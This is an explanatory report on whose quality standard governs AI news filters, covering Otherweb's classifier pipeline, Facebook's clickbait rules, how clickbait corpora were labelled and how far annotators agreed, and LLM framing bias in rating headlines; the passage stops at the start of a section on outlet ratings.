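# Whose standard of quality governs AI systems that filter news for users?

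## What an AI news filter does, step by step

A news filter controls which news a user sees by removing some articles and rewriting others or placing them lower. News aggregators, the apps and websites that gather articles from many publishers into one feed, all need a filter because publishers put out far more than anybody can read. Some aggregators now use AI to judge quality. The software decides, for instance, whether a headline is clickbait (written to win clicks by withholding or exaggerating what the article says) or whether an article informs readers at all. It usually decides this before the reader opens the app, so the reader sees only the articles it kept.

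To judge quality, an AI news filter needs a standard, which may come from the people who labelled the examples the software learned from, a firm that rates publications, the company behind the app, the training of a language model, the reader's own settings, or the state. The source of the governing standard can change from one step of a single filter to the next.

Otherweb, a free news aggregator from Austin, Texas, is a useful first case because its founder, Alex Fink, has talked at length about how it works. It opened on 1 August 2022, according to Texas Public Radio's September 2022 report *Tech company grades news articles for readers*. Fink's fullest description is in *Otherweb Cuts Junk from Your News Diet*, an undated interview with Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, on the podcast Reimagining the Internet. The interview must date from autumn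 2022 or later, because Otherweb already had phone apps, which were still only planned in September. Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new products, lists a second launch in November 2022 on its page *The makers behind Otherweb*.

Fink complains that publishers produce whatever people click on because advertisers pay per click or per view. He returns to the example of a CNN headline that Google News once showed him, "Stop What You're Doing and Watch this Elephant Play with Bubbles".

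### One article's route through Otherweb

In Otherweb as Fink described it to Zuckerman, six things would determine whether a reader saw the elephant story: the list of outlets, the labels on the training examples, the classifiers, the weights that combine their results, the cut-off, and the reader's settings.

The first step is choosing which outlets to include. Otherweb took articles from just over a hundred outlets, which Fink described to Reimagining the Internet as "the best of the best". It excluded all articles from any other outlet, whatever their quality. Zuckerman's feed drew on The Guardian, Reuters, the BBC, Fox News, the Washington Examiner and MailOnline, among others. Including an outlet did not mean endorsing everything it ran. In 2024, Fink complained on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the science section of the Daily Mail, the newspaper behind MailOnline, was all clickbait.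 Otherweb also left out every site with a paywall, regardless of the quality of its journalism, which excluded the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg. Fink took a paywall as a sign that the publisher did not want to share, and he thought CNBC was enough to cover most financial stories.

If CNN is on the list, the story goes on to the classifiers, which are programs that assign an item to a category, usually with a probability attached. Otherweb had separate classifiers for several traits, including attention-grabbing headlines, subjectivity, propaganda techniques and hateful language. A classifier learns from examples instead of written rules. People called annotators first mark many examples as "clickbait" or "not clickbait". These marks are the training labels, and the program adjusts itself until its answers match them. Fink told Texas Public Radio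 that Otherweb's annotators marked sets of around 10,000 articles and headlines, that the company threw out the inconclusive ones, and that the model then learned to "emulate what the humans do". The annotators, or whoever wrote their instructions, therefore set the standard at this step.

Some of the labels came from outside the company. The propaganda classifier used a dataset from QCRI, a research institute in Qatar. The public description of a clickbait classifier from Otherweb's company, *distilroberta-clickbait* (2022), lists 32,000 labelled headlines from the data-sharing site Kaggle and a second set from the code-sharing site GitHub. It reports an accuracy of 99.6%, which is how often the classifier agreed with the labels on its evaluation set of headlines. Even a classifier with perfect accuracy would let through the headlines that the people behind the labels would have let through.

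Fink has a decent reason for using many small classifiers. People can argue at length about whether an article is good, but he told Zuckerman that if you show ten people a headline and ask whether it was written to grab attention, most will probably give the same answer.

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and counting them requires a benchmark, which is a set of human judgments to score it against. A false exclusion is an article that the filter removes as low quality although the benchmark counts it as acceptable. A missed item is one that the benchmark counts as junk but the filter lets through. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Texas Public Radio that a false exclusion could happen when a reporter quotes a politician's hateful words and the software scores the report itself as hateful. Fink conceded that this happened at Otherweb. Readers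 can see missed items but not false exclusions, so their complaints probably push a filter towards removing more.

Otherweb then combined the separate results into one grade out of 100, the ValuRank score. Fink no longer claimed objectivity for this step, telling Reimagining the Internet that the way the factors combine is "basically just us trying to match people's intuition".

The cut-off is the score below which the filter removes an article. A higher cut-off removes more bad articles but also more decent ones. Fink told Zuckerman that Otherweb removed more than half of the articles even from the hundred outlets it had chosen. He said they were "just not being informative", which could mean that the cut-off applied to a single classifier for informativeness or to the combined score. On The Jim Rutt Show he described the tool as binary, so an article just below the cut-off is removed in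 the same way as one far below it.

An article that passes the filter gets a "nutrition label" modelled on those on food packaging, a summary in a few bullet points, a new headline if the original was clickbait, and a link to the source. Readers can also adjust the feed themselves. Zuckerman could restrict his to politics and move a slider to ask for more or fewer stories; at the far end it gave him 2,546. Fink said in a July 2024 interview with The Digital Insider (*Alex Fink, Tech Executive, Founder & CEO of the Otherweb*) that users control every quality threshold in the app. But a reader who never opens the settings gets the thresholds the company chose.

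### What has changed since

The hundred-outlet version of Otherweb is probably gone. By January 2024 the label showed an article's tone, the complexity of its language, and the number and diversity of its sources, according to Tech Brew's *How this newsfeed startup seeks to filter out an onslaught of AI junk*, and Fink put the audience at 7 million a month. That April Otherweb announced a chatbot with access to more than 900 news sources, and described its feed as drawing on "hundreds of trustworthy sources" filtered by 20 AI models. According to the undated App Store page for version 4.9.0, *Otherweb*, listed under the company's registered name, Valurank, the app uses 20 models and lets readers control publications, categories and the number of articles in each. In December 2024 Otherweb counted over 16 million active readers, including people who saw its selection through widgets on other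 companies' sites.

So the pipeline above describes the app from 2022 to 2024 and is not a reliable guide to what it does in December 2026. The "more than half" figure comes from when the app used the short list of outlets. With several hundred outlets coming in, the share that the filter removes could now be much higher or lower.

Fink argues that outsiders can trust the app despite such changes because the company published many of its classifiers and datasets for anyone to inspect. He told The Jim Rutt Show that this constrains whoever runs the company later, since a successor could add a political slant only in public or by visibly closing the code. He also offered a cash reward to anyone who could find political bias in the models. His argument works for the classifiers but not for the algorithm that governed the app's feed, which Fink told Tech Brew in January 2024 was "embarrassingly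 simple" and which the company had not published. Yet the company promises on the App Store page that "there are no black boxes".

### What a filter can do to an article

Otherweb does several different things to articles, and people who argue about "filtering" often mean different ones. Exclusion removes an article from what the user can see in the product, while demotion only places it lower. The difference shrinks as the feed gets longer. The last of Zuckerman's 2,546 politics stories, for example, was technically available to him but hard to reach. Still, a determined reader can scroll to a demoted article, and its publisher can find it and measure how far it fell.

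Labelling leaves the article in place and attaches a judgment to it. This is the mildest of the four, though Llansó pointed out to Texas Public Radio that a format borrowed from food packaging looks authoritative. A subjectivity score appears in the same sort of box as a calorie count, but it is a program's estimate of what some annotators would have said rather than a measurement.

Headline rewriting replaces the publisher's headline but keeps the article. Fink told Reimagining the Internet that Otherweb did this to spare readers headlines that did not match the story, and to help the company stay within fair use, the American copyright rule that allows some unlicensed copying. A new headline on an Otherweb story therefore did not necessarily mean that the old one was bad.

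### Low quality, and what it is not

Fink told The Digital Insider that Otherweb's main business is "not fact-checking. It's form-checking." The models check for restrained language, references for claims and an absence of persuasion techniques. He thinks form is a fair guide to truth because people who tell lies also want attention and write accordingly. He granted that someone could in theory write a falsehood in exactly the style the models check for, but said this doesn't happen in practice. He offered no figures to support this broad claim. A careful liar has good reason to write soberly, and an honest reporter may sound excited about exciting news. In its April 2024 announcement, Otherweb went further than Fink, its founder, and said that the system "effectively detects and filters misinformation".

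The elephant story helps to distinguish these categories. As far as anyone knows, it was true. It breaks no law and favours no party. It isn't obviously clickbait, since the headline fairly describes the content, an elephant playing with bubbles. Fink himself called it neither disinformation nor fake news but "a pure time waster". He objects to the subject, which is an editorial judgment that readers who enjoy such stories may reasonably not share.

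For illegal material, a legislature or court sets the standard and the filter's operator has to follow it. With partisan material, the operator must decide whether to judge at all. Otherweb built and published models that sort articles into left, right and centre, but kept them out of its own product. Fink told Tech Brew that even the most balanced classification would offend people, since someone on the right will see the extreme left in a piece labelled centrist. Leaving out political labels does not make the other classifiers neutral, though. If annotators found one side's prose more "subjective", the filter would remove more of it.

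### What other products do

Judging by the public record, few of the better-known products exclude items for poor quality, and the largest systems rank them instead. Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that Grok, the language model from his AI company, would rank all content on X and would process more than 100 million posts a day. By November, Grok was ordering both the "For You" and "Following" feeds, according to *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026). As the paper describes it, Grok promotes and demotes posts but does not remove them for poor quality. The paper also mentions Attie, a tool from the rival network Bluesky that builds a feed from the user's own description of it.

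Google Discover, the feed of articles that Google serves to smartphone users, is harder to classify. Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reports that Google had already downgraded publishers' posts in favour of material from X and YouTube. It then began to replace some links to publishers with AI-written summaries. One summary, about Jennifer Lopez's appearance at a concert, grouped 14 publishers together. Nicola Agius, who runs Discover strategy for the newspaper group Reach, could click through only to the main one, People magazine, although the others had taken different angles. This comes close to excluding the other 13, yet nothing suggests that Google had judged their articles to be poor.

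There is even less evidence about Apple News. Fink said in passing that it handles paywalls better than Google News does, but that concerns access and doesn't show that Apple removes articles for low quality.

Most of the small AI news apps group and summarise articles. Android Authority's *I tried out the top AI news apps* (2025), a survey sponsored by one of the apps it lists, reports that Ground News takes in some 60,000 articles a day and groups them into clusters that show who covered what and from which political side. LetMeKnow does much the same, and readers themselves can exclude sources by political leaning. Particle writes summaries in several styles and, according to TechRadar's *A news app is using AI to curate clarity over clickbait*, adapts the feed to each reader's interests. Despite its headline, the TechRadar article describes no step at which Particle removes clickbait.

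The clearest current case of an AI filter excluding articles is a public news page that the programmer Patrick Meenan built alone in a few weeks, mostly for his own reading, and documents in *news-tldr.com* (Meenan, 2026). Meenan chose the feeds by hand and deliberately included outlets with left-wing and right-wing slants. A small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, reads each new article, extracts the main points, scores its "impact" and flags sponsored material. The pipeline then drops sponsored and low-scoring articles. A larger Gemini model groups the remaining stories, picks the top news and writes a neutral headline and two bullet points for each story, using only quotations that ordinary code has checked against the original text.

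Unlike Otherweb, Meenan hired no annotators and trained no classifier for clickbait or subjectivity. A general-purpose language model supplies the score on request, and its instructions and training determine what "impact" means. The checking was also largely automatic. Models from several companies evaluated Gemini's performance at each stage and refined its instructions, while Meenan steered and reviewed the results. The code is public, so anyone can read those instructions, but not the training that determines how Gemini interprets them. Meenan says the system costs no more than 20 cents a day to run. He adds that for a serious service he would rather buy the hardware and run models under his own control, and would probably not let Chinese models do the editorial work.

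## How clickbait is defined, labelled and detected

A clickbait classifier reproduces somebody's idea of clickbait, and people use the word in at least four ways. They may mean that a headline withholds what readers need in order to understand the story, that it exaggerates, that it doesn't match the article, or that it leads to something trivial. *Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016) quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition, which covers content "whose main purpose is to attract attention" and draw visitors to a page. That definition doesn't settle the matter, because plenty of respectable headlines have the same purpose.

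Four headlines show how the definitions differ. The red carpet and apples headlines are examples from a Facebook announcement, *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016). The Google headline is a news publisher's tweet, which Potthast and Hagen (2018) reprint in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*. The elephant headline is Fink's example from CNN.

| Headline | Withholds? | Exaggerates? | Mismatch with article? | Trivial? |
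|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll Never Believe Who Tripped and Fell on the Red Carpet…" | Yes (who fell) | A little | No, if the article names the person | Yes |
| "Apples Are Actually Bad For You?!" | Partly (how many apples?) | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Google is the second most powerful brand in the world. See who's first" | Yes (who is first) | No | No | Debatable |
| "Stop What You're Doing and Watch this Elephant Play with Bubbles" | No | Only the urgency | No | Yes |

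A filter that checked only for withheld information would remove the Google headline, although it tells readers one true thing. The filter could well keep the apple headline, which misleads readers because, as Peysakhovich and Hendrix explain, apples are bad for you only if you eat too many every day. Only a filter that penalized triviality would have much reason to remove the elephant headline.

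Researchers disagree about what makes something clickbait. Broscoțeanu and Ionescu (2023), in *A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo*, told the annotators of their Romanian news collection to look for teasers, questions to the reader and emotional wording, but to base the label on whether the headline matched the article. Potthast, Gollub and colleagues (2018), in *Crowdsourcing a Large Corpus of Clickbait on Twitter*, do not count triviality as clickbait. Their annotators kept marking gossip as clickbait, so they added a note to the instructions not to confuse irrelevance with clickbait. Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026), in *ClickGuard*, come close to counting triviality when they describe clickbait as content that entices people to click but "offers very little reward for doing so".

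Potthast and colleagues note that one can define clickbait by how it arises (publishers tune their messages for clicks), what its writers intend, what it does to readers, or whether readers perceive it as bait. They chose perception because researchers can ask readers what they perceive but can hardly prove what a journalist intended. They accept that this definition excludes headlines that manipulate people without their noticing. It also makes the standard depend on which readers one asks.

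### Facebook's three rules

Between 2014 and 2017, Facebook introduced three rules against clickbait, each based on a different measure. All three lowered the ranking of posts in the News Feed, users' main feed, without removing them.

*News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) defined click-baiting as using a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. It supported this definition with a survey in which people preferred, 80% of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read on. Facebook enforced the definition by tracking users' behaviour instead of examining headlines. It measured how long people stayed away after clicking a link, and how many liked, commented on or shared the story compared with how many clicked. A quick return or a low ratio counted against the post.

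This measure probably caught the Google type of headline, since a reader needs only a second or two to learn who is first. It could also catch a two-sentence report of an election result. The trade publication Digiday objected at the time that the measure might hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently. The apples example would probably have provoked enough comments to pass.

In 2016 Facebook moved from identifying clickbait by users' behaviour to relying on its staff's judgment of headlines' wording. Staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether each withheld information that readers needed to understand the article, and whether it exaggerated in a way that created misleading expectations. They also checked one another's work. Software then identified phrases that were common in the clickbait headlines and absent from the others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook lowered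 the ranking of all posts from Pages and web domains that consistently posted clickbait, including posts with plain headlines, until they stopped posting it.

The third rule was more precise. Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017), in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, announced that Facebook would now judge individual posts as well as Pages and domains, and would score headlines separately for withholding information and for exaggeration. By then the staff had sorted hundreds of thousands of headlines. In 2016 one of their example headlines, about a woman who looked under her couch cushions, had ended with "I Was SHOCKED!" In 2017 the same headline stopped at "And Saw THIS…" because it now illustrated only withholding.

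None of these rules treated triviality as clickbait. They did cover mismatches between a headline and its article, but software that looks for phrases cannot detect them. The apples headline might have passed with calmer punctuation. Facebook published no error rates with the three announcements, so outsiders could not tell how many decent posts it demoted. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, noted that the company's interest in the problem was not "entirely altruistic".

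### Where the labels come from

Most later classifiers learned from public collections of labelled headlines. Two of these, from 2016 and 2017, are still widely used, and their makers built them in opposite ways.

For *Stop Clickbait*, Chakraborty and colleagues treated the headlines of 18,513 Wikinews articles as non-clickbait without reviewing them. Wikinews is written by volunteers, has a style guide for headlines and checks articles before publication. For clickbait, the researchers collected 8,069 articles from BuzzFeed, Upworthy, ViralNova, Scoopwhoop and ViralStories. Six volunteers reviewed these headlines, with at least three assigned to each, and judged 446 not to be clickbait, including some from BuzzFeed's news section. The researchers then drew 7,500 headlines from each category. In effect, they labelled most headlines according to their opinion of the website that published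 them.

Potthast and colleagues, of the Webis research group, chose the 27 news publishers with the most retweets on Twitter, whatever their reputation. They sampled at most ten tweets a day from each over five months, for a total of 38,517. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay, rated each tweet as not, slightly, considerably or heavily clickbaiting, for one cent a tweet. Every batch of ten contained two tweets with a known answer, and the researchers rejected 35.9% of the work they reviewed. By majority vote, the workers judged 9,276 tweets, or 24%, to be clickbait, according to the Webis dataset page. The corpus includes the BBC and the New York Times as well as BuzzFeed and Breitbart, and each tweet was labelled individually.

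Many of the workers had never thought about clickbait, so their instructions quoted definitions from Facebook, Wikipedia and other sources. Facebook's idea of clickbait thus influenced a corpus that independent researchers built.

### How a classifier can learn the outlet

If all the clickbait in a corpus comes from sites like BuzzFeed and all the clean headlines come from Wikinews, a classifier can learn from any feature that separates the two groups of sites. House style is much easier to detect than withheld information. Chakraborty and colleagues found contractions such as "they're" and "you'll" in about 22% of their clickbait headlines and 0.6% of the others. Subject matter also differed: the most common grammatical subjects included "dog", "girls" and "mom" in the clickbait, and "bomb", "earthquake" and "president" in the other headlines. A classifier could score well on such a corpus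 by sorting headlines by topic. It would then flag a plain, informative headline about a dog and miss a teasing one about a president.

The corpus later grew to 32,000 headlines. *Semi-Supervised Confidence Network aided Gated Attention based Recurrent Neural Network* (2018) lists its outlets, which by then included the New York Times, The Guardian and The Hindu. This is probably the Kaggle set of 32,000 headlines that the company behind Otherweb names as training data for its clickbait classifier. If so, some of that classifier's 99.6% accuracy may come from distinguishing BuzzFeed headlines from Guardian headlines.

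*ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), not to be confused with the browser extension of the same name by Michaluk and colleagues, suggests that style accounts for much of a detector's accuracy. Its full model reached 96.9% accuracy on the 32,000 headlines. A version that used only counts, such as the number of pronouns, adjectives, question marks and characters in a headline, still reached 88%. This isn't proof, because real clickbait also relies on pronouns and question marks. But the second version reached 88% without any information about what the headlines were about, so it could not have been checking whether they withheld something important.

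Misinformation detectors can have the same problem. *Yesterday's News* (2024), which presents a benchmark for them, warns that models will learn to identify an article's publisher and infer the label from that, instead of judging the article. The benchmark therefore masks or removes text that identifies the publisher.

As a simpler safeguard, Broscoțeanu and Ionescu trained their models on three Romanian news sites and tested them on three others, so that recognising a site's style could not raise the score. They also had people label every article, and found that the share of clickbait ranged from 17% to 71% depending on the site. Giving every article from a site the same label would therefore have mislabelled many of them, including 29% at the site with the most clickbait.

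*Stop Clickbait* did test its classifier outside the corpus. In April 2016, 37 people used it as a browser extension on sites including CNN, Facebook and the New York Times, and it was right 94% of the time according to their reports. So it had learned more than the difference between Wikinews and BuzzFeed. However, the figure depends on users noticing and reporting mistakes, and the extension retrained every day on their reports. It did worst on the New York Times, where about one flagged headline in six was a false alarm, though false alarms tend to make up a larger share of flags on any site with little clickbait.

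### How far annotators agree

Two annotators who label the same headlines will agree on some of them by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people label the same 100 headlines, each marks 30 as clickbait, and they agree on 80. If each had marked 30% at random, both would have said "clickbait" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and "not clickbait" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so chance alone gives 58% agreement. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Most of the 80% raw agreement comes from the 60 headlines that neither annotator marked as clickbait. At least one of them marked each of the other 40, and they agreed on only 20 of those.

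Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators. It was 0.79 for the clickbait set in *Stop Clickbait*, which researchers call substantial. For the Webis corpus it was 0.21 on the four-point scale and 0.36 after the researchers merged the scale into two classes. Careless workers probably don't explain the lower agreement, since trained experts reached only 0.35 on the group's earlier corpus. Potthast and colleagues suspect that the 0.79 is misleading, because annotators who are given headlines from notorious sites, without hiding the source or mixing in other headlines, are very likely to see what they expect.

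Potthast and colleagues happened to run nearly the test that Fink imagined, in which ten people judge the same headline. They collected ten yes-or-no judgments of clickbait on each of 2,992 tweets, and on average 8.5 of the ten matched the majority. Fink was right to expect that most people would agree, but much of this agreement is the kind that kappa discounts, because most tweets are plainly not clickbait.

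Readers can agree that a headline is clickbait and still disagree about whether a filter should remove it. Chakraborty and colleagues showed 200 clickbait headlines to 12 regular news readers and asked which they would block. For each pair of readers, they divided the number of headlines both would block by the number at least one would block, and the average was 0.15. The researchers concluded that no single blocking rule could suit everyone, so they built a personal one for each reader. Among the 16 people who used this personalised blocking most, 89% of the blocked links were ones they were content to have blocked.

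#### What disappears with the disputed headlines

Otherweb removed inconclusive headlines from its training data "to not confuse the model", as Fink told Texas Public Radio. This practice is common and defensible. If annotators split three to two, the label is partly luck, and a company that wants to catch only blatant clickbait may not need the borderline cases.

In the worked example, removing the 20 disputed headlines leaves 80 with a kappa of exactly 1, and a classifier that learns them well can score close to 100%. But one in five incoming headlines is still of the disputed kind, and the classifier will give these scores too, even though it was trained on none like them. If the company also removes disputed headlines from its test set, it has no way to notice how arbitrary these scores are. Fink did not say how many items Otherweb dropped.

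In *What Makes You CLIC*, Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues (2025) found no general link between how much annotators disagreed about a Croatian headline and how hard it was for their model to classify. A company therefore can't rely on the model's uncertainty to find the disputed cases.

A clickbait detector can be trained on data that preserves disagreement between raters. In a 2017 competition on the Webis corpus, Potthast and Hagen asked teams to predict each tweet's average clickbait rating rather than a yes-or-no label. One team also trained its system to predict how widely a tweet's ratings would spread, and its results improved. A filter built this way could avoid removing items that people are likely to disagree about.

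### From word lists to language models

The earliest tools looked for stock phrases. Downworthy, a browser add-on with a fixed list of such phrases, correctly classified 76% of the headlines in *Stop Clickbait*. Chakraborty and colleagues reached 93% with a standard learning program that weighed 14 features, including headline length, slang, odd punctuation and common word sequences. This kind of method is easy to inspect because anyone can look up which features counted against a headline.

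Researchers usually report a detector's quality as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of flagged headlines that are labelled clickbait in the benchmark. Recall is the share of the benchmark's clickbait that the detector flags. F1 is high only if both are high.

Michaluk and colleagues report an F1 of 91% for ClickGuard, a browser extension that detects clickbait, and publish the counts behind it. Of 4,000 test headlines, about half of them clickbait, the detector correctly flagged 1,785, raised 150 false alarms and missed 208. Precision is therefore 1,785 / 1,935 = 0.922, recall is 1,785 / 1,993 = 0.896, and F1 is 0.909. In a feed with less clickbait, false alarms would make up more of what the detector flags.

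ClickGuard uses a language model from OpenAI to turn each headline into 1,000 numbers that represent its meaning, and adds 15 measures of style, an older method. *Click It or Leave It* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026), the fuller account of the system, reports an F1 of 0.864 for the model's numbers alone and 0.821 for the style measures alone, so each contributes something. One style measure is a "baitness" score, which averages scores for eye-catching features, curiosity, sentiment and ease of reading. A headline therefore scores higher if it is easy to read or contains a number. Few editors would accept either as a rule for identifying clickbait, but the classifier learns how much weight to give the score.

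The training data limit what we can conclude from the 91%. Michaluk and colleagues pooled the Webis tweets with two Kaggle sets, one of them the 32,000 headlines sorted by outlet, and drew both training and test items from that pool, so the detector may have scored higher by recognising outlets. The labels also came from people using different definitions from the researchers', so a trivial but honest headline, which offers "very little reward", might not be labelled clickbait in the test.

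Developers now usually detect clickbait by fine-tuning a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. They train it further on labelled headlines. Broscoțeanu and Ionescu trained a Romanian BERT to treat clickbait as a mismatch between headline and article. Their model converts the headline and the article into two lists of numbers and measures the distance between them. Training penalizes the model when a non-clickbait headline is far from its article or a clickbait headline is too close. This version reached an F1 of 0.885 on the unfamiliar sites, against 0.817 for ordinary fine-tuning.

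Yet a publisher might prefer the ordinary version. About 6% of the headlines it flagged were false alarms, against 8% for the other version, which got a higher F1 score because it caught more clickbait. F1 gives precision and recall the same weight, so it is a poor basis for choosing a filter if you think removing a decent article is worse than letting a bad one through.

The best scores that the makers of four corpora reported in their own tests (for Webis, in the competition) line up with how far the annotators agreed:

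| Corpus | Where the headlines came from | Kappa | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Clickbait (English, 2016) | Clickbait and clean headlines from different sites | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| RoCliCo (Romanian, 2023) | Six sites, three for training and three for testing | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| CLIC (Croatian, 2025) | 30 sites | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Webis (English, 2017) | Tweets from 27 publishers | 0.36 | 0.68 |

One would expect this pattern, because no model can predict a label that was partly luck, but four corpora with models from different years can't establish a general rule. Reported results on the Webis tweets are better for newer systems. Chawla and colleagues, for instance, claim 94% accuracy, but they count 15,536 clickbait posts in their version, more than the 9,276 clickbait posts in the whole corpus, so their labels must differ from the original ones.

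#### Asking a language model directly

Instead of training a model, a developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a headline is clickbait, with or without a few examples in the prompt. In three recent studies, this method did worse than a model trained to detect clickbait. Michaluk and colleagues told the models that clickbait means sensational, misleading or emotionally manipulative titles, and allowed them to answer only 0 or 1. GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.71 without examples and 0.82 with them, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.84.

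In *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025), Nofar, Portal and colleagues set out to build a clickbait detector that also identifies the tactic a headline uses. They listed ten tactics, such as the curiosity gap, exaggeration and direct appeals to the reader. To get examples with known tactics, they had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary headlines. For instance, a headline reporting that Meta's spending plans had caused its shares to slump became "Why Did Meta's Huge AI Bet Send Its Stock Tumbling Overnight?" A fine-tuned BERT detected clickbait with an F1 of 0.91, far above GPT-4o (0.40 to 0.43) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.46 to 0.47).

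There are two reasons to doubt this comparison. First, all the clickbait came from GPT-4o and all the clean headlines from journalists, so BERT could succeed by recognising GPT-4o's style, just as an earlier classifier could recognise BuzzFeed's. Second, the published figures don't seem to come from a single test. The share of clickbait in a test set can be calculated from accuracy, precision and recall. If the figures refer to the clickbait class, clickbait made up nearly half of the headlines in BERT's test but between a tenth and a sixth in the prompted models' tests. A smaller share of clickbait lowers precision and F1 even for a good detector.

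The Croatian study is sounder, because its headlines are real and the way they were selected gave annotators no hint about how to label them. Anđelić and colleagues sampled headlines published from 2000 to 2024 on mainstream and fringe sites. Eight volunteers labelled the headlines without seeing the articles, and each headline got five labels. They judged 53% of the 2,907 usable headlines to be clickbait. BERTić, a small model trained on Croatian and related languages, reached an F1 of 0.78 after fine-tuning, while the best prompted model, Mistral 7B, reached 0.73. The test set had only about 290 headlines, so that difference could be due to chance.

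GPT-4.1 scored 0.60 with a bare request in English, 0.43 when the researchers added a definition of clickbait, and 0.68 when they added examples instead. Perhaps the volunteers were applying a looser standard than the written definition, and the model could pick up that standard only from the examples. If so, a company's published definition of clickbait may not accurately describe what its filter removes.

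The mistakes show where the standards differ. Prompted models repeatedly flagged a headline reporting that five American soldiers had been killed in Iraq within 24 hours, which the volunteers considered plain news. The models did not flag a headline about a son on the electoral list of the HDZ, a Croatian party, and a father on the election commission. The volunteers had labelled it clickbait, presumably because it gives no names, but it also looks like a report on a possible conflict of interest, which many readers would not want filtered out.

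All the models in these studies are older than the leading models of December 2026, which may well do better. Even with a stronger model, someone still has to specify whose definition of clickbait it should apply.

### One event under five headlines

A model that judges headlines may also respond to their wording when it is supposed to judge the events they describe. Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured this for Chinese news in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*.

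The researchers first measured how manipulative real headlines are. They coded 63,926 headlines, published between January and September 2026 by Xinhua, China News Service and Jingchu Net, on a five-level scale from objective description to several kinds of manipulation at once. The top two levels, which start at suspense or threat, made up 6.8% of headlines at Xinhua, 10.1% at China News Service and 17.2% at Jingchu Net. Health news had the highest share of any subject, at 25.2%. The most common device was a startling number, which appeared in 20.7% of all headlines.

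The researchers took 30 real events, invented 30 more, and wrote five headlines for each: an objective one, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive slant, and a restatement in the passive. They added 29 pairs of naturally occurring objective and manipulative headlines. Four Chinese models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was on five-point scales. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers requested each rating five times, and they obtained 16,591 valid responses in the main experiment. In another condition, the researchers also gave the models the article.

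The table shows the change in points compared with the objective headline. The last column shows the share of the severity bias that disappeared once the models could read the article.

| Model | Misleadingness, negative verb | Severity, emotional wording | Severity, positive slant | Bias removed by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | +1.06 | +0.65 | −0.47 | 75% |
| Dots3-note-preview | +0.85 | +0.88 | −0.52 | 80% |
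| MiMo-v2.5-pro | +0.70 | +0.76 | −0.47 | 54% |
| LongCat-2.0 | +0.33 | +0.71 | −0.34 | 64% |

The differences in the misleadingness column may not be errors, because a loaded verb may really make a headline more misleading. The 20 people whom Zhou and Zhang asked for comparison also rated such headlines as more misleading, by 0.76 points. The severity columns are more troubling because the event is the same under all five headlines, so its severity rating should not change. The naturally occurring pairs also showed the effect, but it was weaker, at 0.19 to 0.54 points.

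Emotional wording made the models rate a headline as more misleading and the event it described as more serious. A news filter that demotes clickbait would therefore rank such an article lower, while one that selects important news would rank it higher. A publisher that knows which kind of filter it faces can adjust its wording to suit.

Supplying the article is an easy remedy, and the reduction was statistically significant for all four models, but it doesn't remove the effect entirely. If the percentages apply to the shifts from emotional wording, shifts of 0.16 to 0.35 points remain, which can still matter for an article near a cut-off. Meenan's news page, where Gemini reads whole articles, is presumably less affected than a filter that sees only headlines.

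Zhou and Zhang acknowledge several weaknesses. Some headlines changed several things at once, so the effect of the emotion can't be separated from that of the approximate number. The models already knew of some of the real events, although the invented events gave similar results. The averages lack confidence intervals and don't account for correlation between ratings of the same event, so a fuller analysis could change the effect sizes. The results cover only one language and models from one year.

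### Quoted speech and satire

A classifier that reads the whole article may still misjudge it if it cannot tell who is speaking. Otherweb has trouble with hateful quotations, which Fink described as "a problem we would like to solve at some point", because a politician's slur adds the same words to an article whether the reporter endorses it or exposes it. A reporter who paraphrases the slur gets a better score than one who quotes it exactly, although the exact quotation is usually better journalism. Such errors are likely to affect reporters who regularly cover extremists the most.

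Clickbait detectors have a milder form of the same fault. In the Croatian study, quotations and quotation marks in factual headlines were among the features that misled the language models. Michaluk and colleagues list the quotation mark, like the exclamation mark, as "bait" punctuation. A headline that quotes a minister's outburst word for word will therefore look a little more like clickbait than one that tones it down. Language models that read a whole article can probably distinguish quotations from assertions more often than Otherweb's classifier could in 2022, but none of these studies measured how often.

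Satire is harder to classify because the text itself may give no sign that it is satire. Broscoțeanu and Ionescu distinguish it from both fake news and clickbait because, although the events are invented, the author wants to make people laugh and readers know it. A good satirical headline imitates serious news, so a clickbait detector may accept it as a genuine report and a misinformation detector may remove it as a lie. Readers usually recognise satire by the name of the publication, which careful researchers try to hide from their models.

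## How news outlets came to be rated for quality

Some news filters classify articles by the name of the publication, much as readers recognise a satire site by its name. These filters rely on outlet ratings, which are scores or labels given to whole publications and applied to everything they publish. A filter that uses ratings doesn't need to judge each article, but it applies the standard of whoever rated the outlet. Otherweb's list of about a hundred outlets was a crude rating with only two grades.

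### From codes of conduct to scores

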